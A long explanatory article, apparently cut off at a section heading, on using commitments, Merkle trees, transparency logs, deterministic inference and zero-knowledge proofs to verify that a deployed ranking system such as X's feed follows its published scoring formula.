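# Proving cryptographically that a deployed ranking system optimizes its declared objective

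## What a ranking system optimizes and what a platform could prove about it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order, such as posts in a social media feed, videos beside the one now playing, or products in an online shop. Companies that run these systems often say publicly what the systems maximize, for example expected watch time or interactions between friends. This statement is the platform's declared objective, and its most exact form is a formula with numerical weights. People outside the company cannot normally check it, because they see the feed but not the model that ordered it. AI assistants raise a similar problem, because users have only the maker's word for which model answers them and what the maker trained it to do.

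Zero-knowledge proofs offer a partial remedy. They let one party show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data, and researchers have begun to apply them to feeds. Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 the computer scientist Daniel Kang announced such a proof for the ranking model of Twitter (now X), which was not public even though the code was. In December 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, urged X to "ZK-prove every decision made by the algorithm", according to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for ZK-Proofs in Social Media*. How much people could learn from such a proof depends on how the platform turns a pool of posts into a feed.

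### From a pool of posts to a feed

Scoring every post on a platform for every user would take far too long, so the system starts with retrieval, a fast, rough step that picks the candidates for scoring. In Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description last updated in June 2026, a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 posts. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes two sources of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a search across the whole platform. For the search, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then drops duplicates, old posts and posts by authors the user has blocked.

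A larger model next predicts how the user would react to each candidate. The version of X's system released in May 2026 estimates fifteen probabilities per post, among them the chance of a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. The scoring formula turns these into one number:

score = sum over all reactions of (weight × predicted probability)

A hypothetical formula gives a like 1 point, a reply 10 points and a tap on "not interested" −50 points. For post A, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.2% of "not interested", so A scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.10. For post B, the chances are 5%, 2% and 0.1%, so B scores 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.20 and ranks above A. If a like were worth 10 points, A would score 1.00 and B 0.65, so A would rank above B with the same predictions.

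"Weights" has two meanings here. The formula's weights are a short list of numbers that staff choose. The model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers it learns in training and uses to make predictions.

Platforms adjust the feed after the model scores the posts. X lowers the scores of accounts that appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, keeps the top of the list and then removes spam and violent material. A separate module inserts the advertisements. Meta also mixes the types of content to avoid showing several videos in a row. The declared formula governs only one of several stages, and a post that retrieval missed never receives a score. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which should make checking easier because a checker could recompute a single post's score on its own.

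### What "optimizes" can mean

When a platform serves a feed, "optimizes" means little more than "sorts". The system computes the declared score for each candidate and puts the highest first, and arithmetic is enough to check whether it did so.

In training, optimizing instead means adjusting the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from what users did. A model with a low loss predicts likes accurately. Any preference for posts that attract likes comes later, from the ranking formula. A platform could therefore describe its formula truthfully but misdescribe its training, or the reverse.

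Companies also optimize by choosing between designs. In an A/B test, staff give a random group of users a changed version of the system and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes a case from Facebook. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world", trained a model on the answers and used it to rank such posts lower. Objectionable content fell, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. It made that choice based on the number of app openings, which appeared in neither the scoring formula nor the training loss.

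Platforms optimize for engagement instead of the business goal itself because, Narayanan argues, nobody can measure how showing one post to one person affects revenue or loyalty months later, whereas every post yields an immediate record of whether the person engaged with it. This proxy can mislead even the company. Facebook found that more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Ranking systems can also have aims other than engagement. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) sets out sixteen objectives that can guide recommendations, including independent advice, sponsored placement, favouring the platform's own products and learning users' preferences.

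A cryptographic proof can in principle cover sorting and training, because both are computations. But people choose between designs, and a company can make those choices for reasons that aren't recorded in any file.

### Four claims that can come apart

A platform that says its system optimizes the declared objective may be making any of four claims. Each can be false while the other three are true.

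The identity claim is that the system now serving users is the one the platform committed to. Suppose a platform commits to a large model and uses it for every feed an auditor examines, but uses a smaller model that costs less to run for all other feeds. The identity claim is then false, even though the examined feeds are correct, the large model was trained as declared, and users may be just as satisfied. *zkComposer* (2026) raises this worry about paid AI services, where a provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer requested.

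The scoring claim is that the committed system ordered a given feed by the declared formula. This claim fails if the committed code contains a multiplier that the declared formula leaves out, even if the platform runs exactly the system it committed to. Twitter's 2023 code release came close to an example. In a separate note for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan pointed out that the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, while the company's sales page advertised a boost only for their replies.

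The training claim is that the declared procedure, loss and data produced the committed model. A platform might declare that it trained on the reactions of all its users but leave out everyone under 25. Every server could still run the resulting model and feed its outputs correctly into the declared formula, and surveys could still find users satisfied. The omission would matter because models learn their patterns from data. Narayanan expects two models trained on the same data with different algorithms to behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

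The last claim, the effect claim, is that the system achieves the platform's stated goal in practice. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula for "meaningful social interactions" to show people more from friends and family. In 2019 it realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and that posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach. Narayanan identifies a likely cause: the formula weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. Facebook cut this to 1.5 times in 2020 but kept a high weight on comments, which may also have rewarded divisive posts. Even flawless proofs of identity, scoring and training would not have prevented these problems. Testing an effect claim requires measuring how the system affects people.

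### Why publishing the code does not settle the matter

Platforms give three main reasons for keeping their models secret. One is commercial. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies increasingly treat model weights and training data as trade secrets. Narayanan is unpersuaded, at least about the algorithms, because the large platforms use similar ones and discuss them openly at conferences. His argument is weaker for a trained model, which a competitor could copy.

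The second reason is gaming. Someone who knows how a spam filter works can write spam that passes it, and in 2023 Twitter withheld even the training code for most of its classifiers of forbidden content. Platforms sometimes later publish what they withheld for this reason. In early 2026 X withheld its formula's weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports that X published them in August. Personal data is a harder obstacle to overcome. Ranking models learn from what people read, liked and blocked, and Narayanan judged that Twitter could not release its models without violating users' privacy.

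Code without the model is not enough to reproduce a feed. Twitter's 2023 code lacked even the formula, which staff changed so often that they stored it elsewhere. Even if a platform published everything, a reader could not tell from the files whether the company's servers run them. Elon Musk, X's owner, in effect conceded this in July 2026, when he promised to publish X's entire codebase and invite outside reviewers to confirm that the app uses it. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports the promise and recalls that X had never updated the 2023 release despite similar promises. In December 2026 Mick, a user who reads each release, could not tell whether even a single new penalty was live, because its final switch was not in the public code (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

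Other ways to check a secret system all have drawbacks. A trusted third party could inspect it, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues observe that the inspector needs rare expertise, strong security and the trust of both sides, and that often no such party exists. Several parties could instead use multi-party computation to compute jointly on the hidden data, but this requires an enormous amount of communication if some of them may cheat. The same researchers roughly estimate that training one small image model this way could take 5 petabytes of communication and $450,000 in network fees. Trusted hardware, in which a protected processor signs a statement about the code it is running, requires trusting the chip's manufacturer.

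### Commitments

The cryptographic approach begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, outputs 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a model with billions of weights. Changing one character of the input gives a very different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

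A commitment is a short published value, usually made with a hash, that fixes hidden data. To commit to the invented formula above, a platform could add a long random string to the line "like 1, reply 10, not interested −50", hash the two together, and publish the result while keeping the line and the string secret. Without the random string, an outsider could hash every plausible set of weights until one matched. With it, the commitment is hiding, meaning it gives outsiders no usable information about the weights. The commitment is also binding. To claim later that a reply was always worth 5 points, the platform would have to find a different line and random string with the same hash, which is infeasible.

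A commitment shows only that the data has not changed. The platform may have committed to a model it never uses.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier can check a plain commitment only once the platform opens it, which reveals the secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier doubts that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. The verifier holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. A prover who sees colours always answers correctly. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and would be right twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. Repeated correct answers therefore convince the verifier that the balls differ, without revealing which one is red.

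The example has the three properties that *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) lists in its definition of such proofs:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces an honest verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no cheating prover succeeds, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether the verifier could have produced a convincing record of the exchange alone. Here that is easy, because the verifier already knows each correct answer.

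For a feed, the statement might read: "I know a set of formula weights and a random string that hash to the published commitment, and these weights put these posts in this order." The weights and the string stay hidden, while the commitment, posts, predicted probabilities and order are public. Soundness prevents the platform from swapping the formula after it publishes the commitment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) states the equivalent guarantee for a language model with a declared objective: the trainer cannot substitute other weights, change the objective or claim a value for it that the committed model does not reach.

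A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond what the public parts already reveal, but those parts can reveal a good deal. For example, anyone who can see the predictions for A and B, and that B is ranked first, can infer that a like is not worth 10 points if the other two weights are as stated.

Most proofs for machine learning don't require rounds of questions. The most common kind, a zk-SNARK, is a single short message that anyone can check without contacting the prover. To make one, the prover first rewrites the computation as a circuit of additions, multiplications and table lookups, and most of the computational overhead comes from this step. Checking a proof is fast, taking about ten milliseconds in measurements by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues.

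### Who would check

If a proof takes little computation to check, more people can act as the verifier. A user could receive a proof with each feed and compare it with the posts on the screen. A creator may worry instead that the platform is quietly hiding their posts, and the evidence for that is in other people's feeds. Zero knowledge matters most in this case, because the platform would have to answer the creator without revealing what those people read.

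An outside auditor can ask broader questions, such as whether the platform suppresses certain posts. In the protocol of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the auditor sends the platform a test to run on its committed model and data, and the platform returns the result with a proof that it ran the test honestly. A regulator starts from a legal rule, such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. Franck and Peitz point out that users and businesses often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid for its placement, or because the platform is favouring its own product.

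Unlike users, auditors and regulators have no direct knowledge of what appeared on users' screens, so a platform could give them valid proofs about feeds it never showed to anyone.

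## X's published ranking formula as an example of a declared objective

No one can prove that a feed follows a declared objective unless the platform states that objective precisely enough to calculate with. X has come closer to doing so than its rivals. In August 2026 it published the numerical weights of its scoring formula and much of the code around them. Earlier that year, Engadget described X as the only major social network to have opened any part of its ranking system. X's releases provide a concrete formula to test, and they also show how much of a feed such a formula does not explain.

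### From the 2023 code to the August 2026 release

Twitter's first release, in March 2023, left out parts including key parameters, model weights and data, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* (2023), an analysis from New York University's CSMaP research centre. The ranking code also lacked the formula, but Jeff Allen, a former data scientist at Facebook, found weights in an accompanying readme file. In that file a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the file soon changed, a small exception to Hutchinson's later report that the company never updated the release.

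In January 2026 X published a new system built on Grok, the language model of Musk's AI company xAI. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X's documentation as saying that the engineers had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, now predicts reactions from the user's history of likes, replies and shares. Musk promised an update every four weeks. The release again omitted the weights. Rumours had circulated of a 75-fold boost for replies, but VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that developers who looked for it found that X had hidden the constants.

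A larger update followed on 15 May. xAI's *x-algorithm* (2026), the notes accompanying the code, describes a pre-trained model and a single script that runs retrieval and then ranking, so that outsiders could try the two stages together. The update still omitted the formula's weights. A developer writing as nisalrenuja read the May code and found that the weights were settings staff could change on the running system without installing new software.

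X published the weights on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces part of a TechCrunch report, put the new codebase at 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. The new codebase included the filters that remove or restrict posts. According to Antipov, it also included the code X uses to train and run Phoenix, its prediction model, along with synthetic data for experiments.

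On the same day, X began testing a tool that lets users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their reach over the past month. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the stated aim of letting people "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". X first offered the tool to a random group of accounts at least a year old. The tool reports X's own records, so it cannot show users whether the company is hiding a label.

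### The weights

The figures below come from people who read the repository in August, and their readings agree. The marketing agency Foreground Digital gives the longest list in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). Antipov reports the same values for the main reactions, and Social Media Today printed the negative values rounded.

| Predicted reaction | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shares the post by copying its link | 20 |
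| Replies, quotes the post or sends it by direct message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The formula also adds 0.004 for every second the model predicts the user will spend on the post. A predicted visit to the author's profile has a weight of zero.

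The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report a post, not the numbers of likes and reports the post has already received. X explained this in a comment added to the code on 14 August, after readers divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X also said that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. On those figures, the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term.

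A weight therefore combines how much X values a reaction with how rare it is, so the 20 points for a copied link do not mean that X values forwarding a post forty times as much as liking it. To find out which reactions dominate the feed, an outsider would also need the typical probabilities, which come from the live model.

The correction is also relevant to whether a hostile group can bury a post by reporting it. X says that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed, and that it mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the repository, accepts that the formula does not deduct a fixed amount for each report, but says coordinated reports could still influence training or moderation, which are outside the formula.

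### What happens after the sum

The weighted sum is not the final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces five adjustments, which the system applies in this order:

1. If a post's total is negative, the system squeezes it into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
2. One post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can rise to about the 15th or 16th place.
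3. When an author has several posts in the batch, the first keeps its full score, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The share never falls below 25%.
4. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
5. Among roughly the top 150 posts, a diversity step passes over some high scorers because they resemble others. A setting between 0 and 1, currently 0.65, fixes how far score outweighs variety.

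The shares in the third step fit the rule 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k, where k is the number of the author's posts already ranked. Someone who saw only the two parameters in the settings file, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, could easily think the second post keeps 50%. A declaration that listed only the parameters would allow both readings.

Staff descriptions can be even less precise. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reported that in August Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to a study of ragebait on the platform by saying that X had given its reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. People who read the code found that it adds 15 to the weight rather than multiplying it by 15. If two users follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase.

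Other parts of the system can override the score. Visibility rules decide whether a post may appear, and they apply 26 fewer checks when the user follows the author. One label, marked for emergency use only, keeps a post out of the home feed whatever its score. After ranking, the advertising module may reorder posts so that advertisements sit next to suitable ones. A user who refreshes within three minutes may get a feed built from the earlier scores, so a checker would need to know when the system calculated them.

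### A worked example

Suppose that Phoenix makes the following predictions for two original posts. The user follows both authors, and neither follows back.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 0.06 | 0.0300 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | 0.03 | 0.1500 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.002 | 0.0400 | 0.002 | 0.0400 |
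| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 | 0.0001 | −0.0234 |
| **Total** | | | **0.1166** | | **0.1966** |

Post B ranks first because the model predicts more replies to it. Suppose that X's servers use a reply weight of 0.5 while the published file still gives 5. Post A then scores 0.0716 and post B 0.0616, so A ranks first. Someone reading the code could not detect the discrepancy, and neither could the user, since the feed does not display the predictions.

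Even someone who had the predictions would learn little about the reply weight from one pair of posts. B outranks A at any weight above 1, so B would appear first whether the weight was 2 or the declared 5.

Seeing A ranked first would also not prove that X had departed from its formula. If the user and A's author follow each other, A's reply weight is 20 and its score rises to 0.2666. If B comes from an account the user does not follow and is that author's second post in the batch, B's score is multiplied by 0.75 × 0.625, which lowers it to about 0.092, below A's. An outside checker would need all these facts about the user and the batch before a surprising order could count as evidence of a departure.

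X's code contains a real example of this uncertainty. In November, X added a label for posts that fish for replies, and its description says that the ranking ignores predicted replies to posts with that label. Applying this rule to B would lower its score from 0.1966 to 0.0466 under the August weights. The last switch for the rule is the one that Mick could not find in the public code, so an outsider cannot tell which score B would receive.

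### A formula that keeps changing

The weights changed after August. Mick, who follows each release, recorded the weight for "not interested" at −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in early December. By early December, the weight for a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708, and the weight for a click had fallen from 0.4 to 0.274.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of the weighted sums, so doubling every weight would leave every post in its place. This makes the changes harder to interpret than they look. Between August and December, the penalty for one "not interested" fell from the equivalent of 86.4 likes to 78.7, but it rose relative to a copied link, whose weight stayed at 20.

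Different users may also get different formulas at the same moment. Antipov notes that some settings of the boost for new authors depend on the experimental group X has assigned a user to. The published file is a copy, and *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August release, dates the copied weights to 12 August. For an auditor to hold X to a formula, it would need a date and, during an experiment, a statement of which users it covers.

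### What critics asked for and what X released

Researchers had objected to the earlier releases mainly because of what X left out. The computer scientist John Thickstun called the January code "redacted" when Engadget asked about it. The August release dealt with several of the gaps:

| Gap in earlier releases | After August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weights of the formula | Public, with later updates |
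| Filters | Mostly public; some rule files are missing, and several cutoffs carry the placeholder 9.99 |
| Training code | Public, with synthetic data |
| Trained model | A pre-trained model is public, the live one is not |
| User data | Still private, as is the method for building a user's history |
| Match between code and servers | No public check |

The live model is probably the most important omission. Outsiders can run the ranker themselves, as Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch, but without the live model they will get different probabilities from X's, and so different scores.

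*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues from the same gap that political bias could be harder to see in the Grok-based system. Earlier versions, it says, showed preferences for Musk's posts in the code itself, whereas any such preference would now be inside the trained model. A model that learns from likes, replies and reposts could favour insults and outrage because they attract reactions, even if no line of code mentions either. This is a good reason not to infer neutrality from code that shows no preference, but it does not establish that the live model has a political slant. Researchers would have to measure that in the feeds people receive.

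### The promised check against X's servers

In July, Musk promised to release the entire codebase, along with an outside check that the app uses it. The August release covered only the "For You" feed and left out parts of that. By early December, there was no public sign that any outside reviewer had checked whether the app uses the released code.

Tang (2026) writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, invited her to help with X's release, but she does not report inspecting the company's servers. She also writes that publishing the running weights alone "would not even pin which system was released".

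An inspection of the kind Musk described would let reviewers compare the software on X's servers with the public repository and read the settings in force that day. But X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between mid-August and early December. If its staff can still alter weights without installing new software, as they could in the May version, a reviewer's finding might be out of date the same day. To cover feeds served after the reviewers leave, X would have to publish a fixed record of each version as it goes into use and give outsiders some way to link a feed to that record.

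## Committing to one deployed system

A ranking system is made of many files: models for retrieval and for ranking, the formula's weights, the code, the filter rules and a long list of settings. Before anyone can prove a fact about "the system X ran on 3 October", the platform has to commit to what all those files contained that day. It needs one short value that covers all the files, and a way to show an auditor one file while keeping the others secret.

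### From many files to one root

The usual tool is a Merkle tree, which hashes the files separately and then hashes the results together in pairs until one value, the root, remains. With four files the calculation looks like this:

```
leaf 1 = hash(random string 1, model weights)
leaf 2 = hash(random string 2, formula weights)
leaf 3 = hash(random string 3, code)
leaf 4 = hash(random string 4, settings)

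left   = hash(leaf 1, leaf 2)
right  = hash(leaf 3, leaf 4)
root   = hash(left, right)
```

The platform publishes only the root. If an auditor then asks to see the formula's weights, the platform hands over that file, random string 2 and two hashes, leaf 1 and the right branch. The auditor computes leaf 2, then the left branch, then the root, and compares the result with the published value. If the platform had altered a single weight, the roots would differ. The auditor learns nothing usable about the model, the code or the settings.

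Doubling the number of leaves adds one hash to this check. A platform could cut a large model into about a million blocks and open any one of them with 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Opening a leaf reveals everything in it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) commits in this way to the intermediate values a model computes while answering a query, then opens a few of them in the clear. The paper acknowledges that the opened values leak information about the model. To prove something about a leaf without opening it, a platform needs a zero-knowledge proof.

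A root also covers only the files that went into it. If the platform leaves out the diversity step or the file of emergency switches, it can change them without changing the root. As one safeguard, the platform can let an auditor inspect the code, list every setting it reads, and check that each has a leaf. For example, the switch that Mick could not find in X's public code would have to appear among the settings, and X could reveal that leaf without revealing the others.

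### Why a plain hash would give the formula away

The random strings in the leaves matter most for short files. Antipov lists fifteen weights from X's August formula, most of them round numbers such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. Suppose X had kept the next version secret and published a plain hash of it. An outsider who knew the August list could guess that up to three of the fifteen weights had changed and try 1,000 possible values for each. That makes about 455 billion lists. A good graphics card computes more than ten billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could hash them all in under a minute. X's past changes would also help the outsider guess, because the first two that Mick recorded to the "not interested" weight were both increases of exactly 10%.

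Some cryptographers made this mistake in late 2026, when they posted a hash of a paper's title to show that they already knew of an unannounced result from Anthropic. Gagliardoni (2026), in *The Anthropic "Breakthrough" Cryptanalytic Nothingburger*, recounts that other people recovered the title within minutes by trying likely ones, a few hours before the official announcement. They could do this because there were too few plausible titles, not because the hash function had failed.

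With a random 256-bit string in the hash, the guesser would have to try 2^256 strings for every candidate list. Each leaf needs its own string, because opening one leaf exposes its neighbour's hash. In the tree above, an auditor who receives the model weights also receives leaf 2, and could work out the formula from it if that hash didn't include a random string.

Fresh strings change a leaf even when the file behind it is the same, so outsiders cannot see which parts of the system the platform has updated. A platform that wants to show that its formula has not changed since last week could keep the old leaf in the new tree.

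### Showing everyone the same root

A platform could still cheat by giving auditors the root of a compliant system and users the root of a different one. Cryptographers call this equivocation. Neither group could detect it alone, because each would see only one root, and every proof it received would check out against that root.

The web had a similar problem with certificates, the files a browser uses to check that it has reached the real google.com. Hundreds of organizations could issue them, and a site's owner had no way to learn of a false one shown only to a few victims. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar created a certificate for Google's domains, which attackers then used against people in Iran. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper of Google responded with *Certificate Transparency* (2013), a design for public logs of certificates. Chrome has required logging for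 newly issued certificates since 2018.

Each log is also a Merkle tree, and the operator can only add to it. The operator regularly signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries and the current root. A short inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in the tree, using the same kind of path as the auditor's check above. A short consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains the whole of an older one in the same order, so the operator cannot delete or rewrite an entry undetected.

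For a ranking system, each entry would hold the root of one deployed version and the time it went into service. The log's operator could still keep two separate logs and show them to different people, so outside witnesses check for this. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. A user's app would then accept a root only if it appears under a head that enough witnesses have signed. If the app requires signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting heads need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. If it requires four of five, at least three must have signed both, but two witnesses going offline can stop the log.

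Certificate Transparency relies less on witnesses than this design would. Browsers generally ask for promises from at least two logs to include a certificate, and a plan for browsers to compare tree heads with each other never became common. The logs still allowed Google to discover in 2015 that Symantec, a large issuer, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

That case also shows a limit of the precedent. Google recognized the false certificate because it knew it had never asked for one. Nobody outside X knows what X's weights should be, so a false entry in a ranking log would not look wrong to them. The log would still establish that everyone saw the same history and that X could not revise it afterwards.

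### A system that changes while people use it

A ranking model may last only minutes, while certificates last for weeks or months. *Monolith* (2022), a paper by engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, describes a recommender that learns from users' reactions as they arrive and copies the updated parts of its model to the serving machines about once a minute. Frequent updates to the Merkle tree are fairly manageable, because the platform has to rehash only the blocks that changed and the paths above them. The log stays manageable too, since adding a root every five minutes makes about 105,000 entries a year, and proving that an entry is among them takes 17 hashes. Timing is harder, because new versions reach servers gradually. Several are live at once, so each feed would have to carry the version number of the model that produced it.

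Source code releases, by contrast, leave long gaps. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, reported that X changed its ranking in July, between the May and August releases. Musk promised the full codebase that month, but X did not explain how it would keep the code up to date, and IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether to expect a single snapshot or a maintained project. Logging each deployment would at least have dated the July change, even if its content stayed secret.

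Experiments multiply the versions further. Twenty independent on-off tests produce 2^20 combinations, more than a million, and each is in effect a slightly different ranking system. A root for every combination would be unwieldy. The platform can instead commit once to the shared code, to the settings of every test, and to the rule that assigns users to groups, which is often a hash of the user's account number and the test's name. Committing to the rule is essential. Without it, a platform facing an awkward feed could search the million combinations for one that happens to explain it and say that the user was in that group. (Whether the platform fed the right account data into the rule is a separate problem.)

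### The same model can give different numbers

Even with every file fixed, running the model twice may not give the same prediction. Computers round decimal numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips split long sums into pieces and add them in parallel, and the split can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, but this does not remove the effect, which comes from the arithmetic.

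Differences this small rarely matter to a user, but they matter to someone who replays a feed to check it, because changing one digit of the outputs completely changes their hash. The checker could allow a margin of error, but the platform could exploit it. If the checker accepts an error of up to 0.001 in each score, the platform can swap any two posts whose true scores are less than 0.002 apart.

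Deterministic inference removes the variation by making the chip add numbers in the same order however busy the server is. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large language model the same prompt 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers. With their modified software, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of their two deterministic versions, about 60% longer. The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, soon cut the average slowdown to about 34%.

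These figures are over a year old and come from chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to the overhead for a feed. The platform would also incur that overhead on all its traffic, because a deterministic replay is useless if the original run was not deterministic. The fix holds for one type of chip and one version of the software, so a company that serves feeds from several generations of hardware would need to record which one it used.

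### Rebuilding the program from its source

Servers run a program that a compiler has built from source code, and two builds of the same source often differ because the compiler has inserted the date or a folder name. An auditor who has read the committed code therefore cannot match it to the running program by comparing hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the same source and tools gets the same file, byte for byte.

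*公開驗證*, from the small encrypted-diary service 默·Tacet, gives the SHA-256 hash of the program that the service's website sends to browsers. It fixes the exact versions of the two build tools and every software library, and reports that fresh builds in different folders match the live file. Almost all the work is in this preparation, since the build happens once per release and the finished program runs no slower.

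According to the same page, the operator has published its cryptographic core but not yet the rest of the application, so the public cannot rebuild the whole program. The operator also concedes that the method cannot prove that the server will never send someone altered code. Diary users are in a better position than X's users, because their browsers receive the program and can hash it, while a ranking program stays on the platform's servers.

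Reproducible builds do not cover the model either, because its weights come from training. An auditor would need the users' data and an enormous amount of computing power to rebuild them.

### Tang's proposal

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, combined several of these pieces in the proposal of 28 August 2026 that followed SpaceXAI's invitation to help release the For You engine. Tang writes mainly about AI labs, which publish safety cases (arguments that a new model is safe enough to release). Outsiders cannot tell whether the model a lab tested is the one they are using, or whether "Model 4.5" will be the same model tomorrow. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where every component has a hash and the list of hashes identifies the release.

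The proposal has three steps:

1. Each deployed snapshot carries an identity hash as part of the model's name, and deterministic inference makes its outputs repeatable.
2. The lab runs its safety evaluations inside a trusted execution environment, which records the complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs, and signs a statement of what ran.
3. The lab places an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for revealing it, for instance once public models surpass it on every risk the lab tracks. Anyone can then check the old hash and transcripts.

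Until the reveal, zero-knowledge proofs of inference could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The escrow is the most original part, because it lets outsiders eventually check every earlier statement. A lab that published the hash of one model and tested another would know that outsiders will eventually be able to compare the two. But the comparison may come years later, and Tang does not say who would hold the copy or what any of the steps would cost. The holder should at least recompute the hash on receipt, because otherwise a lab could deposit the wrong file and later blame an accident.

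The scheme would need some changes to work for a feed. X replaces its model far more often than a lab releases one, so it might have to escrow a random selection of versions. The trigger would also differ, since a feed's model goes stale and loses its commercial value within weeks. The privacy objection to publishing a trained model doesn't fade in the same way, so revealing the model to a few accredited auditors would be safer than making it public. X would also need the log, because an identity hash in a model's name helps only if people can check whether everyone else was given the same hash.

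### A committed system can sit unused

Even if X used a complete tree, random strings in every leaf, a log with honest witnesses, repeatable arithmetic and a reproducible build, it could still serve feeds from another system. The checks so far concern only files, and none connects a file to the posts on someone's screen. Anchuri and colleagues mention one such fraud, known as fairwashing, in which a provider switches to an unbiased model only during an audit.

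*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the missing link with the example of an insurer that has published a commitment to its audited model for deciding claims. With each decision, the insurer sends the customer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the decision from the customer's own data. A feed would need the same kind of proof for the score of every post.

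## Zero-knowledge proofs that a feed was ranked by the committed model

A proof of the scoring claim connects the committed model, its input data and the order of the posts on the screen. *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* (Kang, 2023) and a companion explainer set out the statement to prove for a single post. The commitment, the input features (data about the user and the post) and the model's output are public, while the model's weights are private. The platform proves that it holds weights that match the commitment and produce that output from those inputs. For a whole feed, it must do this for every candidate post, then prove that it combined the predictions by the declared formula and sorted the results.

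### From decimals to whole numbers

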